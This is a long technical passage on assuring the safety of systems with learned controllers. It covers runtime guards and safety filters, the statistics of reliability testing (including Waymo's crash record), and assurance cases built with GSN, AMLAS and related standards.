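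A safety filter changes an unsafe request as little as possible instead of discarding it. The usual version grew out of barrier certificates, and Aaron Ames and colleagues set it out in a 2017 paper. It finds the command closest to the request that still satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise (*u*(sent) − *u*(requested))², subject to 1.3 ≤ *h* + *u*(sent) ≤ 9.1.

At 8.8 metres, the filter turns a request for 0.4 into 0.3. The table compares three guards when the network keeps requesting 0.4 and demand stays at 0.2.

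| Guard | Command at 8.8 metres | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Switch that returns control at the next safe request | 0 | The level alternates between 8.6 and 8.8, and the pump starts 72 times a day |
| Switch that keeps control until the level is down to 8 metres | 0 | The level moves between 8 and 8.8, and the pump starts 18 times a day |
| Safety filter | 0.3 | The level settles at 8.9, and the pump runs steadily at 0.2 |

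All three keep the tank within its limits, but the rapid switching in the first row would wear out the pump. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module returns control to the learned controller only when the system is safe and stable. The filter causes the least pump wear, but it leaves the level 0.1 metres below the limit. If somebody closed the outlet valve and demand fell to zero, the tank would overflow in the next step.

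### When a main bursts

The tank is at 1.1 metres when a main bursts and the outflow rises to 0.6 metres per step. The guard runs the pump at full power, but the level still falls to 1.1 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.9 metres. The guard has worked as designed, but the proof assumed that demand would never exceed 0.3. The algorithm that Alshiekh and colleagues use makes this limitation explicit. It counts the game as won if the surroundings ever depart from the model, so the shield's guarantee ends at that point.

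A monitor can calculate the demand from two successive levels:

*d* = *h*(before) + *u* − *h*(after).

Here it gets 1.1 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0.6, which is twice the permitted maximum. But the calculation needs the second reading, which is already below the limit, so the alarm comes too late.

If the tank had stood at 5 metres with the pump adding 0.2, the next reading would have been 4.6 and the monitor would have calculated the same demand of 0.6. With the pump at full power, the level then falls by only 0.2 metres per step, which leaves three hours to close a valve. If the crew needs one hour, the tank must hold at least 2.2 metres when the alarm sounds. The pump might be off during the step when the main bursts, so the level beforehand must be at least 2.8 metres. The owner can guarantee the crew that hour by raising the guard's lower limit from 1 metre to 2.8, but this gives up 1.8 of the tank's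 8 metres of usable storage.

With a gauge error of 0.05 metres, the calculated demand can be wrong by 0.1, so the alarm threshold should be 0.4. The burst would still trigger the alarm after one step. Demand would also appear too high if a pump delivered less than the network commanded, and the operator would need a flow meter to distinguish this fault from a burst.

In their templates for safety arguments, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a safety monitor into an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard. At the tank, the demand calculation is an environmental guard, a comparison of the gauge with the flow meters is a health guard, and the check on the network's requests is a behaviour guard.

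### Guards that need perception

The tank's guard needs one number from a gauge, but a self-driving car's guard needs the positions of pedestrians, which usually takes learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with a drone that has to stay inside a block of airspace, where ordinary navigation equipment can supply all the data the guard needs. If a car's guard checks each manoeuvre using the main system's perception, it will approve a manoeuvre that hits a pedestrian the main system failed to detect.

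Designers can sometimes give the guard a cruder sensor, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. It can be better to change the task, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own closed track, where it has much less need to recognise pedestrians.

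Another proposal is to divide the operational design domain into narrow parts and give each its own guard. In slow traffic, the guard could combine radar with emergency braking. On a motorway, it could look further ahead using cameras and conventional software, and reduce speed. The system must then detect which part the car is in. Bloomfield and Rushby think this might be simple enough to do without machine learning. That seems plausible for telling a motorway from a car park, but less so for detecting that fog has made the cameras unreliable.

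Designers can also use two learned systems with different sensors and training data, in the hope that they will rarely fail together. If each misses one person in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person only once in 100 million. In general,

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *c*,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *c*, their covariance, measures how far the two systems struggle with the same situations. Suppose one situation in 1,000 is hard, such as heavy rain at dusk, and each system misses 10% of people in those situations and nobody in the others. Each still misses one person in 10,000 overall. But both miss the same person once in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often as the independence calculation predicts.

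Engineers can test for independence when failures are common. Together, the three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested caught 48% of the network's errors, close to the roughly 51% they would have caught if they had worked independently. But this result gives no assurance about failures that occur once in 100 million cases. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that nobody can validate independence to that standard. They doubt that any set of test cases would have included a pedestrian thrown under the car's wheels, as happened with the Cruise taxi.

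Combining sensors can also introduce faults. The Uber car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and its software kept changing which one it relied on. This was one reason the software kept relabeling the woman, which stopped it from predicting her path.

Learned guards are more useful as a middle layer. Nuclear power stations have a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a much higher standard. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, but the safety of the plant doesn't depend on it. At the water intake, a camera network could stop the gate when a person approaches, and a light beam across the channel could stop it if the camera missed them. The camera would save the beam from having to act often. (How much credit the camera should get in a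 safety argument is a separate question.)

### Systems with no safe state

A failed train can stop and wait for help, but the tank has no single action that is safe at every level. Switching the pump off is right at 9 metres but wrong at 1. There is a safe action for each level, but the guard must know the level to choose it.

Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair. Hobbs and colleagues describe guards that instead keep a route open to a pattern the vehicle can repeat safely, such as a circle for an aircraft or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. Before accepting a command, the guard simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over immediately afterwards. If the backup could not reach the safe pattern, the guard rejects the command. The program that plans these escape routes does not have to be trustworthy, because the guard checks each route and can fall back on the last one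 that passed.

A power grid in the middle of a disturbance is harder. Supply must match demand continuously. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down, and the grid's frequency falls at a rate of roughly

*f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2*H*).

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the missing share of supply, and *H* is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could power the whole grid. If *f*₀ is 50 hertz, Δ*P* is 5% and *H* is 4 seconds, the frequency drops by about 0.3 hertz per second. If nothing responded, it would take just over three seconds to reach 49 hertz, the frequency at which European grids start to disconnect customers automatically.

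If a learned controller runs a large battery that supports the grid, a guard that switches the battery off in response to unusual readings would remove support exactly when the grid needs it. A better backup is the conventional rule of supplying power in proportion to the fall in frequency. This backup should already be running when the guard switches to it, and the handover should be designed carefully because alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

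Even then, engineers can prove the grid safe only for disturbances up to a stated size. The safe set also changes whenever a line fails. A guard that simulates the backup can account for this if somebody updates its model, but operators are least certain of the state of the grid during a disturbance. If the shortfall is too large for any controller, some customers have to be cut off. A guard can do this within a second, but people have to choose which customers in advance.

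### Results and costs

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a guard that treats the pilot as the untrusted controller. It predicts the path an emergency recovery would follow and starts the recovery if that path comes too close to the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

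Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of an aircraft ground-collision avoidance system ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". One pilot's warning helps explain why avoiding interference ranked above preventing collisions: a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To learn what pilots would consider unnecessary, researchers in 1995 asked them to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers let the system act only in the last 1.5 seconds before a recovery would become impossible. Acting this late leaves less room for error in the model, but the designers accepted the smaller margin so that pilots would keep the system on.

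In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) tested the same approach with neural networks on a pendulum and a small rover. They ran the network under Linux and the guard under separate software on the same chip, strictly isolated so that a crash or an intruder on the Linux side could not disable the guard. The guard could also take over if the network's output arrived late. They report that the backup prevented faults caused by the network. Both machines are small laboratory systems, so the experiments are better evidence for the design than for how it would perform in a power station.

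Most evidence from infrastructure comes from simulations. In the D-Town water system, tanks were still outside the safety band 15% of the time after Islam and colleagues added their rule-based supervisor, so the ability to override a learned controller does not by itself guarantee safety. The guard on the small tank can guarantee safety because the pump can meet the highest permitted demand, so the guard has a safe command at every tank level. An owner who wants the same guarantee for a larger system may have to buy bigger pumps.

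## How much testing a low failure rate would need

The proof about the tank's guard does not cover a stuck gauge, so the tank can still overflow. The owner could try to show that the tank meets the regulator's limit of one overflow in 1,000 years by running it and counting overflows.

Suppose a system has the same chance of failure, *p*, in every hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect any other. Its chance of running for *n* hours without a failure is

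(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*).

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the owner needs a test so long that a system with a rate of *p* would have at most a 5% chance of passing. This means that e^(−*pn*) ≤ 0.05, or

*n* ≥ ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

The tank therefore needs 3,000 years of testing without an overflow. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7/*p*, and two raise it to 6.3/*p*.

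For airliners, the usual limit on catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours. Demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. They also report that aviation authorities set no numerical limit for software errors, because no method could establish one with enough confidence.

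### The arguments of 1993

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways to shorten such tests, including running many copies at once. For a system that fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, the average wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard, and the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing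 it improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, a 12-fold increase in testing time made the program less than four times as reliable.

A third approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote on the output. As with paired perception systems, the versions may not fail independently, and testing would take too long to show whether they do. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. In the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

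Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record is worth to an observer who starts with no opinion about the system. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run without failure for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

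### Deaths per mile

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

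Since real cars will sometimes kill people, a more realistic aim is to measure the death rate. Estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. A bigger improvement would take fewer miles to detect, about 1.1 billion by the same formula if the cars had half the human death rate. Less serious outcomes take much less driving to assess because they are more common. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate.

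### When the premises fail

These calculations assume that operation resembles the test, that failures are independent, and that the system does not change.

Rare conditions undermine the first assumption. If gauges stick only in a hard freeze, 3,000 or even 30,000 tank-years in towns with mild winters would provide no evidence about freezing. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into a prediction for another.

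Failures are less independent when systems share a model. Suppose 300 tanks in one region run the same network for ten years, for a total of 3,000 tank-years. A hard freeze comes about once in 50 years, sticks every gauge, and makes every tank overflow. The chance of no freeze in those ten years is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so the record will probably show no overflows. But because a freeze affects every tank at once, 300 tanks provide little more evidence about freezes than one tank would. Each tank's true rate is one overflow in 50 years, which is 20 times the limit.

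A record without failures cannot reassure someone who suspects this kind of dependence, because it may consist of one easy situation repeated many times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies an assessor who doubts that a car's successive miles are independent. Surprisingly, a few failures in the record can allow the assessor's confidence to keep growing as more miles accumulate.

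Retraining breaks the third assumption. Strictly, the count restarts at zero with every new set of weights, because the old record belongs to a different network. If engineers install new weights every month, each version runs for about 730 hours, and a month without failures supports only the claim that the system fails less than once every ten days. If 1,000 independent sites run the same version for that month without a failure, the data support a claim of less than one failure per site every 28 years.

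An update can make a system less reliable, even when it fixes a known fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, and that in some large systems fixes eventually become as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. An owner who wants to reuse evidence from the old version must therefore justify some link between it and the new one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extend the statistics to cover such links. They also suggest that if a simple safety subsystem prevents most accidents, the overall rate may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. The guard at the tank could play this role if engineers leave it unchanged.

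### Starting from partial confidence

Owners usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, but few people can justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is at most *ε*". Of all the priors that fit this statement, it uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

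Suppose the tank's designers aimed for one overflow in 10,000 years (*ε* = 0.0001), and the regulator's limit is one in 1,000 (*p* = 0.001). Let *θ* be the owner's initial confidence that the tank meets the designers' target. If there are no overflows in *n* years, the least favourable prior puts a probability of *θ* on exactly *ε* and the rest just above *p*. The probability that the tank meets the regulator's limit is then at least

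*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives the following requirements:

| Initial confidence in the target (*θ*) | Tank-years needed without an overflow |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong initial confidence greatly reduces the testing needed, but weak confidence raises it slightly above the original 3,000 years. A single overflow also sharply lowers the confidence that the method can guarantee. An owner who started at 90% confidence would reach 99% after 3,000 years without an overflow. If one overflow occurred in that time, and the lowest physically possible rate was one in a million years, the guaranteed confidence would be only 15%. This is because, under the least favourable prior, a tank that meets its target is so reliable that even one overflow would be very unlikely.

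For the airliner standard, the gain is too small to matter. With a limit of one failure in a billion hours, a target ten times stricter and 90% initial confidence, the owner still needs about 95,000 years without a failure. Ten years without a failure would raise the confidence from 90% to 90.0007%. Almost all the final confidence would come from the initial 90%, so the owner would need very good grounds for that figure.

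Zhao and colleagues suggest basing initial confidence on how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula that gives a developer's next system a probability of success of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if the last *n* all succeeded. Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify 90% confidence. But confirming that eight earlier tanks each met a target of one overflow in 10,000 years would take enormous operating records. A proof about the guard is a more practical source of initial confidence, although the gauge and the pump would still need separate assessment.

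The quality of the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car continue. They found that if the monitor's log counts failures without distinguishing needless interventions from missed dangers, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data conservatively. Classifying the failures can require counterfactual tests, since a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not prove that braking was necessary.

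### Simulated disasters

Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing can reach very low failure rates if a system acts rarely and a computer can simulate it quickly. The pump network meets both conditions. It makes 18 billion decisions in 3 billion hours, and a computer could simulate them in about two days at 10 microseconds each. But the simulated gauge sticks only if a programmer has programmed that fault, and only as often as the programmer has chosen.

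Rare-event sampling saves computing time by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur. To correct for this, engineers use importance sampling, which gives each simulated case *x* a weight of

*w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

where *f* is its real probability and *q* is its probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of cases.

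Suppose a hard freeze occurs on one night in 20,000, and engineers simulate 1,000 nights, half of them with a hard freeze. Each freezing night gets a weight of (1/20,000)/(1/2) = 0.0001. If the tank overflows on 10 freezing nights and never on an ordinary night, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.0001/1,000, which is one overflow in a million nights, or about one in 2,700 years. This is within the regulator's limit. Ordinary simulation would need a million nights on average to produce one overflow.

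The estimate depends on the assumed frequency of freezes. If freezes are ten times as common as assumed, the tank overflows about once in 270 years and fails the requirement. The estimate also depends on how realistically the simulator represents a frozen gauge, and engineers may have few real examples to compare it with. It doesn't account for hazards that nobody included. Zhao and colleagues report that the self-driving car company Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. That is more than Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion, but simulated miles can replace real ones only to the extent that somebody has validated the simulator.

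### Waymo's record

Large fleets allow a more direct test, because hundreds of cars can cover in a day the distance one car would take years to drive. Waymo's cars provide the best evidence so far about learned autonomy in public use. The company's latest comparison with human drivers, published on 24 September 2026, covers more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

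The more detailed figures on Waymo's safety data page run to the end of March, when the total was 220.6 million miles. They include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |

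The first row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. Chance cannot plausibly explain such a difference. For 3 crashes in that distance, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is 0.04 per million miles, less than a fifth of the benchmark.

The comparison with human drivers is harder to get right than the statistics. Waymo must report even minor contact to the federal regulator, while many human crashes never reach the police. The company raises the human injury rate to allow for this, but does not do the same for serious injuries or airbag deployments. It weights the human figures towards the areas where its cars drive most, and leaves out motorways. It does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. These choices could shift the percentages somewhat, but they seem unlikely to reverse a 94% difference.

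Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive enough miles before releasing the cars to the public, and Waymo accumulated most of its miles by carrying passengers. Its total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June, more than twice what Kalra and Paddock's test fleet would drive in a year. Waymo's 270 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not establish a death rate.

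The record is even weaker as evidence about rare catastrophes. None of the five cities gets significant snow. If a faulty update or an intruder could disable every car at once, the number of miles would hardly matter, because the whole fleet would have had only one test of each update and a few years of exposure to intruders.

### Grids and reactors

A water company could gather useful evidence in a similar way. With 1,000 small tanks in different climates, it would collect 3,000 tank-years of operation in three years, as long as the network stayed the same.

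A power grid is much harder to test, because millions of customers share a single system. If a regulator allowed a learned grid controller to cause one widespread blackout in 100 years, the operator would need 300 years without one. Fifty grids running the same controller could reach that total in six years, but they would have different power stations, lines and weather, and one fault in the software could affect all of them. If the limit for a reactor were one serious accident in 100,000 years, even 400 reactors with identical controllers would need 750 years without one.

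Waymo could also expand gradually because a single crash harms few people. Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing where society can tolerate failures, but not where the consequences would be irreversible. An operator could not responsibly put a learned controller in sole charge of a reactor to measure its accident rate.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the plant so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable. UK nuclear guidance at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however carefully it was built. Engineers can test for that rate with 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies, which would take three weeks at one a minute. If a learned controller causes an emergency once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails once in 10,000 emergencies, the combination fails once in 100,000 years. Demonstrating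 the controller's rate takes only 30 reactor-years. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the shutdown system is no more likely to fail in emergencies the controller causes than in others, so the shutdown system needs its own sensors and software.

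## How an assurance case is built for a partly learned system

No single piece of evidence shows that the tank is safe enough to run. The guard's proof assumes a working gauge, the gauge's calibration certificate doesn't cover demand, and nobody can test the tank for 3,000 years. The owner has to combine several partial results, and an assurance case sets out how they fit together. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026 defines an assurance case as a reasoned, auditable artefact that supports a top-level claim and includes the argument, the evidence and the explicit assumptions. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, adds that the system must work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". A case for the tank in one town therefore doesn't carry over to an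 identical tank in another, where people may use water differently.

### The parts of a case

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing an assurance case as a diagram.

| Part | Meaning | Symbol in GSN | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the author wants readers to accept | "Goal", a rectangle | The gauge is always within 0.05 metres of the true level |
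| Argument | The reasoning that leads from smaller claims to a larger one | "Strategy", a parallelogram | The gauge was accurate when tested, and it cannot drift far before the next test |
| Evidence | An observation, test result or proof | "Solution", a circle | The calibration certificate |
| Context | Information that readers need to interpret a claim | A box with rounded ends | "Level" means height above the tank floor |
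| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | An oval marked A | Nobody moves the gauge between tests |
| Defeater | A stated reason to doubt any of the above | A claim or piece of evidence with a dashed arrow to its target | The test took place in summer, and cold may affect the gauge |

In a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram, arrows with solid heads point from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads point to its context and assumptions. The diagram may not contain loops, so no claim can support itself. A hollow diamond marks a claim that still lacks support, and a cross marks one that a defeater has overturned. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

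People easily confuse evidence with the claim it supports. The certificate is evidence that the gauge was accurate on the day of the test, but the claim covers the whole year. The step from one day to a year needs its own justification, such as a record of how slowly gauges of that type drift. The Claims, Argument, Evidence notation used by Bloomfield and colleagues makes the need for justification harder to overlook, because each step can carry a "side claim" that explains why the support is sufficient.

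A defeater can also be either rebutting, which is a reason to believe that a claim is false, or undercutting, which is only a reason to doubt it. Suppose the case claims that the town never draws more than 0.3 metres in ten minutes. A reading of 0.34 from last August rebuts the claim. Finding that the flow meter was faulty all last year undercuts the claim, which may still be true. The owner has to change the system because of the reading, but may only need better data because of the faulty meter.

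### A case for the tank

The claim "the tank is acceptably safe" is too vague to check against evidence, so the author first replaces it with a specific one, that the chance of the level passing 9 metres at this site is below 1 in 1,000 per year. A claim about the tank running low would need a separate branch because some of the protection differs. The argument is that the guard keeps the level below 9 metres as long as the assumptions in its proof hold. This gives four sub-claims.

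| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The guard blocks every command that could take the level above 9 metres | The proof by induction; tests of the installed code | The processor runs the code correctly |
| The gauge is within 0.05 metres of the true level | Calibration every six months; comparison with the flow meters | A fault will show in one or the other before it causes harm |
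| Demand stays above 0.1 metres per step, and the tank is protected if it falls below | Twenty years of flow records; a monitor that calculates demand; a float switch | Future demand resembles past demand |
| Nobody changes the guard, gauge or pump without a review | Daily comparison of file hashes; signed work orders | Staff record physical work as well as software changes |

The table omits the learned network because the guard's proof doesn't depend on it. The case would be just as valid if the requests were random, although the pump would wear out quickly.

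A reviewer now asks what happens if the guard signals the pump to stop and the pump keeps running. The motor is switched by a contactor, a heavy relay whose contacts can weld together. All four sub-claims could then be true while the tank overflows. The reviewer should direct this defeater at the argument connecting the sub-claims to the top claim, not at the proof, which is still correct. SCSC notes that reviewers often challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in how the case's author has used it. The owner responds by adding a fifth sub-claim, that the pump stops when signaled, supported by a monthly test and a power meter on the motor.

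### The risk sum

The sub-claim about demand needs a number, because demand will not stay above its minimum for ever. Suppose that once in ten years somebody closes the outlet valve while the pump is running. In 5% of these events, the tank is already almost full and the monitor stops the pump too late. The float switch, set just below 9 metres, fails in 10%. If the two fail independently, and every event that gets past both ends in an overflow, the yearly rate is

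0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005,

or 5 in 10,000, which is half the regulator's limit. If one fault disables both, the float switch adds no protection. The rate is then 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is ten times higher and five times the limit.

The welded contactor is such a fault if the monitor and the float switch both stop the pump through it. The tank exceeds the limit if more than about one in nine of the monitor's failures come from a fault that also disables the float switch. The owner can address the contactor fault cheaply by giving the float switch its own contactor.

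The other inputs are also less certain than they look. If "once in ten years" means two closures in twenty years of records, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate reaches 0.36 a year. Even with independent protection, that rate would mean 18 overflows in 10,000 years. The calculation also covers only one cause. If the gauge sticks once in ten years and the same protection applies, that adds another 5 overflows in 10,000 years, which brings the total to the limit.

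*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) stresses that software failures are systematic, not random. A float switch may stick one day and work the next, but a monitor that receives the same readings will make the same mistake every time. The 5% figure therefore describes how often difficult situations arise. If the maintenance crew always closes the valve at dawn, after the pump has filled the tank on cheap night-time electricity, the monitor could fail every time. The rate would then be 1 in 100 a year, even though the float switch works as well as before.

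### Arguing for the learned part

The tank's case needs no claim about the pump network, but an owner who wants to rely on a camera network to detect people in an intake channel has to argue that it can be relied on. The best-known method for building a case for such a component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method's six stages with a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

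In the scoping stage, engineers work out what the car needs from the network. In the example, the network must detect any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The evidence consists of descriptions of the car, its surroundings and these requirements. The requirements must be worded carefully because, if engineers pool the frames from all signs, a network that never detects one sign in twenty could still score 95%, and the car would drive past that sign.

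Next, engineers translate the requirements into measures that suit machine learning. Here the network must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, a score that reflects missed signs, false detections and how accurately the network locates signs. It must do so across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, sign damage and obstruction. The evidence is an expert review or a simulation showing that a network that meets the translated requirements will also meet the original ones.

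The third stage concerns data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The example uses pictures from Germany for a car that will drive in Britain, so engineers remove the signs that British roads don't have. There are too few pictures of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. To be complete, the data must include samples of every viable one of the 1,728 combinations of listed conditions. This stage yields a justification of the data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and the results of checks on the data.

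During the learning stage, developers keep a log of why they chose a type of network and how they trained it. They test candidate networks on held-out data, then choose among those that pass by weighing missed signs against false detections. The log and test results become evidence in the assurance case.

Verification must be independent of development, and it uses data that the developers have not seen. This data deliberately over-represents difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. If the network is small enough, engineers can also prove some properties formally, for example that fog below a certain density will not change the network's answer on any test image. The evidence consists of the test results, any proofs and a justification of the data.

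In the last stage, deployment, engineers check that the network still works in the car. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software that stores the weights less precisely, so engineers rerun the verification tests on that computer. They also list their assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, and plan how to monitor them.

AMLAS was designed mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. It is less suited to a pump controller trained by trial and error, although one team has applied it to a system, also trained that way, that recommends treatment for sepsis.

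### Standards for the whole system

AMLAS takes the hazards of the whole system as given, and Paterson and colleagues say that engineers must combine it with guidance that covers those hazards. York's companion method, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), starts from the operating context and the hazardous situations that could arise in it. It also covers what the system should do when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. At the waterworks, engineers using SACE would ask whether the gate needs to open at all while staff are on site, a question that work on the camera network alone would not raise.

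UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but lets the developer choose the methods. It also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep a metre away from pedestrians. Frequent breaches would be a warning even if the car had never hit anyone. The equivalent indicator at the tank is how often the guard overrides the network.

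ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It adapts the established safety process for car electronics to learned components, from requirements and data to monitoring on the road. It draws partly on AMLAS. A waterworks could use its methods but would need its own lists of hazards.

### Where learned software falls short

A complete set of AMLAS evidence would still not put a learned component on a level with conventional safety software. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, examine the gaps between the two using established principles of software safety. The principles come from Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, who found them in standards across industries and call them the "immutable core" of any justification of software safety. There are five, and learned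 components have most trouble with the second and fourth:

1. The safety requirements must address the software's contribution to hazards. This is easy for a pump and hard for a camera, because nobody can fully specify what a person looks like.
2. The requirements must keep their meaning as engineers turn them into a detailed design. In ordinary code, an engineer can trace the 9-metre limit to a particular inequality. A trained network has no such design, and its examples take the place of a specification.
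3. The finished software must satisfy the requirements. Engineers can prove this for some small networks, but for large ones they rely mostly on tests.
4. Engineers must find and control any hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces. A reviewer could notice a line of code that replaces a missing forecast with zeros. Nobody reading a network's weights would notice that it keeps pumping when the tank is full.
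5. Confidence must be in proportion to the risk. The weaker the evidence on the other four, the less risk the component should carry.

*Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) makes the stronger objection that the statistical basis of large language models cannot support the firm assurances that safety engineering needs. It cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks the usual development process, in which each level of design has a matching level of checks. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues are more optimistic in *The Safety of Autonomy*. They consider the existing processes still valid, but think learned perception and decision-making need extra methods. Burton and colleagues also propose extensions, but claim only that these may partly close the gaps.

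### How much credit to give the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a choice between two views. On the dependability view, the case for safety rests on simpler components around the learned part, which gets little or no credit. On the trustworthiness view, the case rests on the claim that careful training, testing and internal safeguards have made the learned part itself safe. The tank's case follows the dependability view, while AMLAS supports the trustworthiness view. Many real cases fall between the two, and Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end.

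Under the dependability view, strong conclusions can follow from weak assumptions. The tank's owner could buy a network from a supplier who reveals nothing about it, and the case would be no weaker. Engineers have long treated ordinary software of unknown origin similarly. The view also directs engineers' effort towards components they can analyse completely. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the alternative often lacks a realistic assessment of how much harm a system could do and how much confidence is therefore needed.

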